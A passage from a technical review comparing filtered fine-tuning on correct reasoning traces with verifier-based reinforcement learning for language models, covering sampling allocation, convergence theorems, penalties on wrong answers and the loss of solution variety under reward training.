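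Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, derive how many samples each problem should get. Their version of filtered fine-tuning averages the gradient within each problem, and the average for a hard problem is noisy because it rests on few traces. If problem $i$ has pass rate $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ samples, and $G_i$ measures the typical size of the gradient from one of its passing traces, the total variance is at most

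$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i n_i}.$$

For a fixed total number of samples, this is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $G_i/\sqrt{p_i}$. If the gradients are equal in size, a problem with a pass rate of 0.04 gets four times as many samples as one with a pass rate of 0.64. The easier problem then supplies four times as many passing traces as the harder one, compared with 16 times as many if both were sampled equally.

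Taken literally, the rule would spend most of the samples on problems that the model can't solve or that have a wrong reference answer. Yao and colleagues therefore add a correction:

$$n_i \;\propto\; \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i+\alpha/p_i^{\,\beta-1}}}.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how quickly the allocation drops as the pass rate approaches zero. With $\alpha=0.001$ and $\beta=2$, values chosen here for illustration, the problem with a pass rate of 0.04 gets about three times as many samples as the one at 0.64, while a problem at 0.001 gets fewer than either. The researchers estimate $p_i$ and $G_i$ from a small initial sample for each problem and update the allocation every ten training steps.

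They added this allocation to GRPO and to RAFT++, a refined version of filtered fine-tuning that draws fresh samples. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| RAFT++ | 36.4 | 49.1 |
| RAFT++ with adaptive sampling | 39.6 | 49.1 |
| GRPO | 38.1 | 49.1 |
| GRPO with adaptive sampling | 40.4 | 49.9 |

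On the smaller model, RAFT++ with adaptive sampling overtook ordinary GRPO and improved two to four times as fast as plain RAFT++, measured in update steps. The larger model also learned faster with adaptive sampling but gained almost nothing in final accuracy. GRPO benefited too, so equal sampling is a weakness of both methods. All these runs refreshed their traces during training, so the results do not show how much adaptive sampling would help when traces are collected only once.

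### Repeating the filter

In the shared-style example, repeating the filter with fresh samples closes the gap. U passes twice as often as V, so each round doubles the odds of U against V.

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, warned earlier that repetition can make a policy worse. They studied agents that learn many tasks by relabelling. If an agent sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall, the developer treats the attempt as an example of how to reach the hall. They show that this procedure averages the agent's behaviour across tasks, then reweights the actions by how often they lead to the desired outcome. The reweighting improves the policy, but the averaging can do more harm than the reweighting repairs. They prove that the procedure can miss the best policy, produce a policy worse than the initial one, and make the policy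 worse with every round.

The damage depends on how unbalanced the tasks are. In a navigation problem where one goal came up nine times as often as the other, the agent learned a near-optimal route only to the common goal. On existing benchmark tasks, a correction that undoes the averaging brought a median gain of only 3%. The gain was 62% when the researchers skewed the distribution of goals and 149% when they skewed the actions.

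Most of the conditions behind this warning are absent from filtered fine-tuning on text. The developer discards a trace that fails its problem and does not reuse it as a solution to another. Averaging has no effect when different tasks never share a state, which is the case in text because the state includes the problem statement. Eysenbach and colleagues also show that with a single desired outcome, such as passing the verifier, repeated imitation reaches the best policy if every update is exact. However, their analysis does not account for a model's limited capacity. A model that treats different problems alike mixes its behaviour across them, much as if they shared a state, so the findings on unbalanced tasks are still a reason to worry about skewed training sets.

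Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning converges in general. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) prove that it does if each update is exact. It converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes takes. An earlier proof for an equivalent method, reward-weighted regression, also showed convergence but did not bound the total number of rounds. Text generation with a token limit meets the new theorem's conditions, although on a single problem, a model that exactly copied the distribution of correct traces would already solve it after one round.

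The rates matter more when outcomes still depend on chance, or when limited capacity forces the same choice on many problems. For a single choice, Brun and Sun show that the number of rounds needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best success rate grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In the shared-style example, their bound is seven rounds to come within 0.01, though six are enough. The bound is much weaker when the best two options have similar success rates. In Russo's bandit, each round multiplies the odds of pulling the better lever by only 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02, so the policy needs about 230 rounds before it pulls that lever 99% of the time.

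For longer decision processes in which later rewards count for less, the bound is $1/\varepsilon^p$, where $p$ can be arbitrarily large. Brun and Sun point out that standard planning algorithms converge much faster. They regard the slow convergence as partly a benefit, because it avoids abrupt changes in behaviour and keeps in use every action that the initial policy took.

Each round requires sampling the whole problem set again and running another fine-tuning job, so developers usually stop after a few. Chaudhry's three rounds made up 3.2 points of the 10.9-point lead held by GRPO, which had refreshed its samples 300 times.

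## Is there proof that imitating correct traces must fall behind?

No proof shows that imitation must fall behind in general. Several theorems show that supervised training on correct traces does worse than training with a verifier, but each holds only in a simplified setting, and the result depends heavily on what the reward measures and which traces the supervised learner gets. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, lists as an open question when pass-or-fail rewards are enough and when training needs richer labels.

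### Variety among correct traces

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) prove the broadest theorem in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*. They compare two learners that each get $n$ training traces and can use at most $H$ tokens per answer. The verifier-free learner copies traces from an expert, while the verifier-based learner gets traces from the base model, each with a score. Filtered fine-tuning counts as verifier-free because the learner gets the filtered traces without scores.

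The score rewards speed as well as correctness. A trace scores one point for every token left in the budget when it reaches the right answer, or 0 if it never does. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, A and C from the running example score 3,800, B scores 2,000 and D scores 0. The expert is the model with the highest average score among those within a chi-squared distance $\kappa$ of the base model.

The theorem puts two conditions on the base model. The first, *heterogeneity*, measures how much the choice of next token affects the score:

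$$\sigma^2(x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{s_h}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim p(\cdot\mid s_h)}\big[Q(s_h,a)\big]\Big].$$

Here $s_h$ is the problem and the text so far, and $Q(s_h,a)$ is the average score if the next token is $a$ and the expert writes the rest. Heterogeneity is closely related to Russo's action-influence. If the first token determines which of the four outputs the model writes, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their scores, about 1,470 points.

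The other condition, *anti-concentration*, requires the base model to beat its own average by a clear margin reasonably often. On every problem, the probability

$$c(x) = \Pr_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r(y) \ge \mathbb{E}[r] + \sigma(x)\sqrt{\kappa}\Big]$$

must stay above some constant $c$. In the example the average score is 1,940, so with $\kappa=0.5$ the bar is about 2,980. No model within that distance of the base model can average more than this. A and C clear the bar, which gives $c=0.3$.

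When both conditions hold, the copying learner can fall short of the expert by an amount of order $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which reaches $H/\sqrt n$ for a highly varied base model. The verifier-based learner falls short by at most about $H/(cn)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $H$ and $n$ both equal to 10,000 and $c=0.25$, $H/\sqrt n$ is 100 points and $H/(cn)$ is 4 points. If the training set grows in proportion to the token budget, the gap grows as $\sqrt H$.

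Cloning is hard because the learner has to work out the expert's habits. For example, the expert may solve some problems by a quick method and others by a slow one. Many slightly different experts could have written the same $n$ traces, and Setlur and colleagues construct a family of them that no copying method can reliably tell apart. The more the next token affects the score, the more a wrong guess can lower it. A learner with scores doesn't need to know the expert's habits, only to recognise which traces score well, and anti-concentration ensures that the base model produces enough of them.

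The $\sqrt H$ gap is modest relative to the maximum score, which is about $H$. The gap is about $1/\sqrt n$ of that maximum, and this fraction shrinks as the training set grows.

The theorem also depends on the score rewarding speed. In the running example, the scores of the seven traces left after filtering have a standard deviation of about 890 points, all of it from differences in length. Under a pass-or-fail score, every token an always-correct expert might write leads to a pass, so $Q$ doesn't vary across the expert's choices. The expert's heterogeneity is then zero, and the lower bound disappears. The theorem is therefore better evidence that copying correct traces wastes tokens than that it produces wrong answers. Setlur and colleagues argue that with a large enough budget, the best nearby expert can keep improving only by solving more problems, so the gap would eventually appear in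 accuracy too.

The proof also idealises the verifier-based learner. This learner uses the scored traces to learn a set of plausible verifiers, then finds the model whose worst score under any of them is highest. The proof assumes the learner finds this model exactly, which GRPO may not do.

### Testing the variety argument

Setlur and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task in which GPT-2 XL, a small older language model, had to include a hidden five-token sequence in its output. For SFT, they sampled traces for each prompt until one was correct, then trained on it. For reward training, they trained a verifier on scored samples and ran REINFORCE against it. With 1,024 prompts, the reward-trained model stayed close to the expert until the token budget became very large, while the SFT model fell further behind as the budget grew. When they made the base model less varied,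 SFT did better than reward training, mainly because the learned verifier was less accurate.

They then used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on the MATH problems. To teach the model to keep trying, they built each SFT target from the base model's samples, with a random number of wrong solutions followed by a right one. They compared SFT with best-of-N, which samples several solutions and picks the one a trained verifier scores highest. Best-of-N used test-time tokens about eight times as efficiently as SFT, and training data about six times as efficiently. It also beat the 32-billion-parameter s1 model, which was trained on Gemini's traces, when both used the same number of tokens.

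As the theory predicts, SFT beat best-of-N on the problems with the least heterogeneity and lost to it on those with the most. The high-heterogeneity problems were more common. About a quarter of the base model's correct traces met the anti-concentration threshold at $\kappa=0.5$, so the condition seems realistic for these models.

These mathematics experiments did not include reward training because it required too much compute at long token budgets. Best-of-N leaves the model unchanged and uses the verifier when answering, so it can discard a bad attempt that an SFT model would have to submit. The comparison shows that a verifier helps at test time, but it is much weaker evidence that a policy gradient beats filtered fine-tuning when neither has a verifier at test time.

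### Why would fresh samples help without new information?

In Setlur and colleagues' comparison, one learner has scores that the other lacks. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, compare two methods that start from the same preference data, which are pairs of summaries in which a judge has marked the better one. The offline method, DPO, directly trains the model to make the preferred summary more probable relative to the other. The online method trains a reward model on the pairs, samples new summaries, ranks them with the reward model and trains on those rankings.

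The new summaries come with no new human judgements. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that passing the preferences through a reward model can lose information but can't add any. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two methods reach the same optimum if the reward model and the writing model can represent the same set of functions and the optimisation is exact.

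In practice, the two methods performed differently. The researchers used both to train Pythia models, a family of open language models, from the same checkpoint with the same preference data and optimiser. With GPT-4o judging the summaries, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across different amounts of data. The researchers then examined five explanations for this gap.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence against it |
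|---|---|
| Fresh samples are valuable in themselves | Their labels come from a reward model trained on the old data |
| Online training stays closer to the starting model | The gap remained when both methods used the same regulariser |
| Extra samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the online training set barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models make better use of broad data | Online training still helped when all the data came from one model |
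| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar text | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar text, which this does not explain |

Their own explanation is that judging a summary can be simpler than writing one, and neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simpler functions. Training can therefore fit a fairly simple reward model from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, while the offline method searches all possible policies.

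If this explanation is right, the online method's advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. One test used two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and the online method gained only about 1 point. Another replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words match a human reference summary in the right order. A reward model would have to memorise the references to predict that score, and a model that had memorised them could copy them out. The online method gained nothing in this test. Both results support the explanation, but each test also changed other aspects of the task, and all the experiments were on summarisation.

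The argument applies only partly to mathematics with a given verifier. There is no judge to learn, so the advantage of learning a simple judge from few examples disappears. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the main difficulty in that setting as exploring a large space of responses when rewards are rare. The information argument also changes, because running a real verifier on a new trace gives a verdict that a fixed set of approved traces doesn't contain, whereas a learned reward model can only extrapolate from old judgements. Fresh samples could therefore help for a reason that the summarisation experiments were designed to exclude. Swamy and colleagues extend their argument to reward models learned from pass-or-fail labels, which is close to the setting that Setlur and colleagues analyse.

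### Imitation without likelihood

The idea that checking is simpler than writing also leads to a criticism of maximum likelihood itself. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a small set of candidates, but assumes nothing about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. It proves that natural forms of maximum likelihood can then fail with any amount of data.

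Suppose a question has 200 possible answers and there are two candidate rules for which ones are correct. The true rule accepts 101 answers and the rival rule accepts 100. They share exactly one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. The learner assumes that the demonstrator picks uniformly at random among the correct answers. The observed answer then has probability 1/101 under the true rule and 1/100 under the rival, so maximum likelihood selects the rival. The trained model picks uniformly among the rival's 100 answers and is right 1% of the time. It could have been right every time by giving the answer that both rules accept.

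Joshi and colleagues construct a learner that does this, using the demonstrations alone:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate rule and gives the answer with the most total weight behind it.
2. When it sees the demonstrator's answer, it deletes every rule that rejects that answer.
3. It doubles the weight of each remaining rule that rejects the learner's own answer.

The total weight never increases, and every mistake doubles the weight of the true rule, so the learner can make at most $\log_2 |\mathcal R|$ mistakes, where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate rules. With a million rules, the learner makes fewer than 20 mistakes.

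The likelihood objective causes the failure in this setting, since another method succeeds on the same correct demonstrations without being told whether its own answers are correct. But if the learner can assume that the demonstrator belongs to a small known set of policies, maximum likelihood is essentially as good as any method. The other method would also be impractical for a large neural network, because it has to track every candidate rule.

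### Learning to turn back

The most striking gap appears in a theorem about search. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) represents reasoning as a walk through a graph. From a fork, $W$ corridors lead to different endpoints, one of which is the target. Each corridor has $K$ stages, and $L$ parallel links join the two ends of every stage. The model picks each move based only on the previous one. It can't use which endpoint is the target to choose a corridor, so it has to try corridors and come back from the wrong ones.

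After pretraining, the model chooses evenly among the available links. SFT then trains it on shortest paths to the targets, in which every move goes forward. The model learns to keep going forward once it is moving forward, but no training trace contains a backward move, so SFT doesn't change how it behaves when moving backward.

Suppose the model has reached a dead end and just crossed a stage on its way back. One link leads on towards the fork and $L$ links lead back across the stage, so the model continues its retreat with probability $1/(L+1)$. If it turns round, its training sends it straight back to the dead end. To escape, it has to cross all $K$ stages without turning round, so the expected escape time grows exponentially with the length of the corridor.

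The reward is 1 for reaching the target, minus a penalty for every step:

$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ reaches the target}] - \beta\,|y|.$$

Going back and forth now lowers the reward, and the trained model learns to keep moving in the same direction. It finds the target in time proportional to $WK$, while Wei and Kim give $WL^K$ for the SFT model. In their simulation, with 15 corridors, 15 stages and 5 parallel links, the reward-trained model needed about 900 steps on average. For the SFT model, the factor $L^K$ alone is about 30 billion.

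The proof depends on the length penalty. A walk continues until it reaches the target, so every trace eventually passes. If the reward were only pass or fail, all traces would earn 1 and there would be nothing to learn. Filtering the model's own walks by success alone would likewise keep all of them and change nothing. Wei and Kim expect a length limit to work too, but their proof uses the penalty.

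The size of the gap also depends on the model having no memory of where it has been. If an outside program stops it from repeating a move, the SFT model's time falls to about $WKL$, only $L$ times that of the reward-trained model. A model that could read the target and choose the right corridor would not need to retreat.

Supervised training can also close the gap without such help. Wei and Kim prove that if the original model is trained with the ordinary SFT loss on the reward-trained model's traces, which include retreats from dead ends, its search time is again proportional to $WK$. Both supervised runs use the same loss, so the exponential gap comes from the missing retreats, not from likelihood itself. Keeping only the shortest traces can therefore be risky, because it can remove these retreats.

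In another theorem, the method that beats supervised training is a form of filtered fine-tuning. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) considers models that compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some training traces are long and work through the bits one by one, while others are short and state only the answer. Learning to give the answer directly is extremely hard, so the trained model's short answers are guesses that are right half the time. If fewer than a third of the training traces are long, the model's most probable output is a short guess, and training on more of the same mixture does not help in any reasonable time.

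Tsilivis and colleagues then prove that STaR soon fixes the problem. All long traces pass the filter but only half of the short ones do, so if the model writes long traces 25% of the time, they make up 0.25/0.625, or 40%, of the filtered set, which is already above the threshold. Each round doubles the odds of a long trace, as in the shared-style example. The researchers class STaR as reinforcement learning, so their theorem shows an advantage for fresh, filtered samples over a fixed mixture, but it does not show that filtered fine-tuning falls behind.

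### When outcome reward has nothing to work with

Reward training also has provable limits. It learns nothing from problems on which every trace fails. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) work out how many verifier calls a model needs when its pass rate is tiny but not zero. They study a simplified language model in which only the last layer is trained, and each problem has exactly one correct response of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$.

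If the base model gives the correct response a probability $\alpha$, the number of verifier calls needed grows roughly as $1/\alpha$, which is manageable for $\alpha=0.01$. But if the base model guesses at random, a response of $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$ has $\alpha=k^{-N}$, so a 20-token response from a vocabulary of 10 needs on the order of $10^{20}$ calls. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that in the worst case no algorithm that relies on outcome rewards and the same base model can do much better. If a verifier checks the response after every token, the model can find the correct tokens one at a time, and the number of calls grows only as about $Nk$, or 200 in this example.

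Supervised training avoids this search because each example already contains the correct response. In the same setting, the error after training on $n$ labelled examples falls roughly as $1/n$, almost regardless of response length. If reward training searches until it finds the correct response for each problem, its updates are the same as supervised ones, and the verifier calls only serve to find the labels. The search is easier on real mathematics problems because many different traces can pass. Even so, while the post-trained Qwen3-8B scored higher than its base version over much of MATH-500, both stayed at zero on the hardest problems.

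Imitation also did better than policy optimisation in one practical case. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) found that training on 1,200 correct demonstrations nearly solved a fault-diagnosis benchmark, while 15 steps of GRPO from the base model had almost no effect.

Some passing traces are not enough either, if they reward the wrong habits. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study models that already have the necessary skills and have to learn which one to use at each step. Their central quantity is the *task-advantage ratio*:

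$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid \text{the model uses this skill at this step})}{\Pr(\text{pass}\mid \text{it does not})}.$$

On average, training makes a skill more likely at that step when $\rho$ is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. In the earlier example of the token "factor", 90% of continuations pass with the token and about 47% pass without it, so $\rho$ is about 1.9 and training reinforces the token.

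Barzilai and colleagues prove that if the right skill keeps a clear advantage at every step, training finds the correct sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of its length. The right skill has this advantage when, for example, each wrong step halves the chance of a pass. Parity without worked examples is much harder. One wrong choice about which bits to include makes the answer no better than a guess, so a correct choice helps only when all the others are correct too. With 50 bits and a model that starts by choosing at random, $\rho$ exceeds 1 by only $1/2^{49}$.

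Training can also move steadily in the wrong direction. In their smallest example, the model makes two choices between skill 1 and skill 2. Using skill 1 twice always passes, using skill 2 twice passes on half the problems, and mixing them always fails. If the model chooses skill 1 with probability $p$ each time, its pass rate is

$$p^2 + \tfrac12(1-p)^2.$$

The pass rate is lowest at $p=1/3$. A model that starts at $p=0.3$ raises its pass rate by using skill 1 less, until it uses only skill 2 and passes half the time. A model that starts just above $1/3$ reaches a pass rate of 1. The training procedure in the proof uses only fresh passing traces, so filtered fine-tuning also has this weakness. REINFORCE follows the same slope. SFT on demonstrations that use skill 1 twice would raise $p$ from any starting point.

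## What do wrong answers add, and what happens to variety?

For a single step on fresh samples, penalising wrong answers does not change the average update. The success of reward training is commonly explained by its learning from wrong answers as well as right ones, while filtered fine-tuning discards the wrong ones, but this explanation does not hold in that ideal case. Any benefit from penalising wrong answers has to come from the ways real training departs from it.

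### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Policy-gradient methods penalise failures by subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward, which gives failing traces a negative weight. If $b$ does not depend on the sampled trace, it cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \nabla p_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0,$$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla\log p_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log p_\theta\big]-b\cdot 0.$$

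The first line holds because the probabilities of all traces sum to one. The remaining expression is plain REINFORCE, which gives failing traces no weight.

The update from a single trace does change, as the toy model with one logit per output shows. Suppose the trainer draws one trace from the running example and updates on it. The table gives the push on the logit of C, the rare correct answer, with no baseline and with a baseline of 0.7.

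| Trace drawn | Chance | Push on C, no baseline | Push on C, baseline 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.1 | +0.90 | +0.27 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | +0.07 |
| Average | | +0.03 | +0.03 |

The averages are equal, but the baseline cuts the variance to about a tenth because C gains a little from every failure instead of depending on rare large increases. Failures therefore make the update less noisy when the number of samples is finite.

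They can also change its direction once the trainer reuses a batch. After the first update, the samples come from an older version of the model, so the first line of the algebra no longer applies. Clipping has a similar effect because it separately limits increases for passing traces and decreases for failing ones, and the two may not offset each other. Dividing by the spread of rewards within a group also changes how much each problem counts.

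### How one correct trace crowds out another

Suppose a model has two correct traces for a problem, each with probability 0.5. The average update is zero. But if the trainer draws one trace and reinforces it without a baseline, a step of size 1 raises that trace's probability to 0.73 and lowers the other's to 0.27. The model then draws the first trace more often, and over many such steps, which trace dominates depends on chance. With a baseline of 1, neither probability would change.

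Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, work out the same effect for individual tokens. If the model samples token $y$ in a passing trace, the push on the logit of each token $v$ is proportional to

$$\begin{cases}\pi_y(1-\pi_y) & \text{if } v=y,\\ -\pi_v\,\pi_y & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\pi_v$ is the model's probability for $v$ at that point. In a failing trace the signs are reversed.

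Suppose the next token could be "7" (probability 0.5), "2" (0.3) or "6" (0.2), and that both "7" and "2" can lead to the right answer. Reinforcing "7" pushes it up by 0.25 and pushes "2" down by 0.15 and "6" down by 0.10, so the other good token is pushed down more than the bad one. Penalising "6" pushes it down by 0.16 and pushes "7" up by 0.10 and "2" up by 0.06. A penalty moves probability to the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, which helps only if those probabilities are reasonably good.

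The formula also implies that a failing trace hardly changes the probability of a token the model is nearly certain of, such as a routine grammatical word, because $1-\pi_y$ is close to zero. Another consequence is that penalties stop once the model no longer fails a problem, while reinforcement of successes continues.

### Training on only successes or only failures

Zhu and colleagues trained one model only on its passing samples and another only on its failing ones. On fresh samples, the two objectives have the same average gradient, because raising the probability of passing lowers the probability of failing by the same amount. Any difference in results must therefore come from practical details, such as using eight samples per problem and making several updates per batch.

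The differences were large. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems and drew 256 samples per test problem.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 | AMC 2023 pass@1 | AMC 2023 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
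| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Both, successes weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Training on failures alone raised pass@1 nearly as much as GRPO did and did not lower pass@256. Training on successes alone also raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256 on MATH by 5.7 points. The AIME figures are much less reliable because each problem accounts for 3.3 points.

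The model's entropy on test problems followed the same order. It stayed close to the untrained model's level under failure-only training. It fell quickly under success-only training and more gradually under PPO and GRPO.

A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. With extended reasoning switched off during training and testing, failure-only training reached 94.0% on MATH and GRPO reached 93.9%, close to the original model's 94.5% with it switched on. Success-only training brought no improvement. The researchers conclude that success-only training reinforces whatever the model currently does most, even when it has a better method available. Both models came from the Qwen family and were already strong at mathematics, which is when redistributing probability should work best.

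*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) retested the idea of giving successes less weight. On OlympiadBench, REINFORCE cut pass@256 by 9.8 points and the version with less weight on successes cut it by 3.9, so the change reduced the loss of variety but did not prevent it.

### Faster at first, slower later

Filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples trains only on successes, so it should lose entropy quickly. Xiong and colleagues observed this in RAFT++, their refined version of the method, on both a Qwen and a Llama model. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed noticeably at about iteration 100, when its entropy had settled at a low level, and GRPO later overtook it.

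An experiment that loosened clipping supports the link with entropy. Ordinary clipping stops rewarding an increase once a token's probability has grown by 20%, so a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the next batch. Raising the limit to 28% for the Llama model let the probabilities of rare tokens rise slightly more. Entropy became more stable, and RAFT++ did better late in training.

The same study found that training on problems with only wrong samples does harm. Its plain version of REINFORCE gives each passing trace a reward of +1 and each failing trace −1. If all four samples for a problem fail, the update lowers their probability and raises that of other traces, most of which are probably wrong too. Removing such problems from each batch improved the training reward more than any other single change. Removing problems on which every sample passed did little, as did dividing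 the rewards by their standard deviation. Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it ignores problems with only wrong samples.

One of the study's ablations complicates this conclusion, because subtracting the group's average reward also gives these problems zero weight but did not improve the model's reward. Removing a problem may differ from giving it zero weight because of how the code averages the remaining samples, but the study does not establish this.

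Chen and colleagues got the opposite result on a different measure. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on problems where all eight samples failed, using penalties alone, and its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above that of the untrained model. Xiong and colleagues ran their ablation on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and measured average reward, so both findings can be right. Penalties without successes may keep a capable model searching, which helps when it has 256 attempts, but make training less stable for a weaker model.

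### Wrong answers from a teacher

With teacher traces, the baseline argument does not apply at all, because the samples never came from the model in training. Wrong traces can then add information even on average. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, tested this with traces from DeepSeek-R1. They first ran ordinary SFT on 78,000 correct traces. They then trained on 53,000 pairs, each with a correct trace $y_w$ and an incorrect trace $y_l$ for the same problem, minimising

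$$L = -\frac{\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}+\alpha\,\frac{\log p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}.$$

The first term raises the probability of the correct trace, and the second lowers that of the incorrect one. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives SFT on the correct traces.

With $\alpha=1$ and a high learning rate, training collapsed, and the probabilities of both correct and wrong traces fell sharply. The logarithm has no lower limit, so making a wrong trace less likely keeps lowering the loss, however unlikely the trace already is. In on-policy training, the model would by then have stopped producing that trace. Penalising a wrong trace can also lower the probability of correct traces that share much of its text. Setting $\alpha=0.8$ prevented the collapse at the same learning rate.

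The second stage raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained with three passes of SFT, from 41.9% to 48.3% on five benchmarks. Two more passes of SFT reached only 45.8%, so extra training on correct traces does not explain the whole gain. DPO on the same pairs reached 47.2%. Variety mostly survived, as pass@16 rose on four of the five benchmarks (from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, for example) and fell only on AMC 2023, from 86.7% to 81.9%.

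Long traces that end in a wrong answer often contain sound steps and useful checks. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) tested SFT on 19,000 teacher traces with wrong answers. The model beat the standard instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model by 31.67 points on AIME 2024, and trailed a model trained on correct traces by 5 to 10 points across the benchmarks. Penalising every token in a wrong trace lowers the probability of the sound steps along with the error, which is another reason to give wrong traces less weight.

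### Does reward training extend what a model can solve?

The loss of variety matters most when a user can draw many samples and check them. If pass@1 rises while pass@256 falls, the trained model is more reliable on familiar problems but solves fewer problems overall. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Reward-trained models solved more problems at small $k$, but their base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its reward-trained version at 128 samples.

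Their controlled run trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH.

| GRPO steps | Omni-MATH test pass@1 | Omni-MATH test pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps and most of the loss in pass@256 came afterwards, so the loss depends heavily on how long training lasts. Five other algorithms in the same comparison scored between 67.0 and 69.7 at pass@256 on the Omni-MATH test problems, three of them slightly above the base model.

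Yue and colleagues make the stronger claim that reward training adds no new reasoning ability. In one comparison, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The reward-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a range of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not. They also found that the base model gives high probability to the trained model's traces, but they tested this on only two problems.

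Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, but a reading of its traces for the hardest GSM8K problems it solved found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's improved its pass@k slightly. Its pass@k was still lower than the base model's, so making the output more random does not restore the lost solutions.

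### Counting different solutions

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) counted the different ways a model succeeds, which pass@k does not measure. They drew 256 traces per problem, separated right from wrong, and grouped traces with similar text. The table gives the average number of groups per problem for 1.5-billion-parameter models on the two mathematics sets and 7-billion-parameter models on HumanEval.

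| Model | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong | AMC 2023, right | AMC 2023, wrong | HumanEval, right | HumanEval, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 | 15.1 | 52.3 | 23.6 | 54.4 |
| Reward training | 3.3 | 46.1 | 8.0 | 21.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| SFT | 22.2 | 82.2 | 26.4 | 36.1 | 48.9 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then reward training | 22.5 | 22.6 | 16.8 | 7.6 | 26.6 | 3.5 |

The number of wrong groups falls partly because a model that fails less often has fewer wrong traces to group. The fall in right groups under reward training is more informative, because the model produced more correct traces but fewer distinct kinds of them. Adding reward training after SFT also reduced the number of right groups in two of the three cases.

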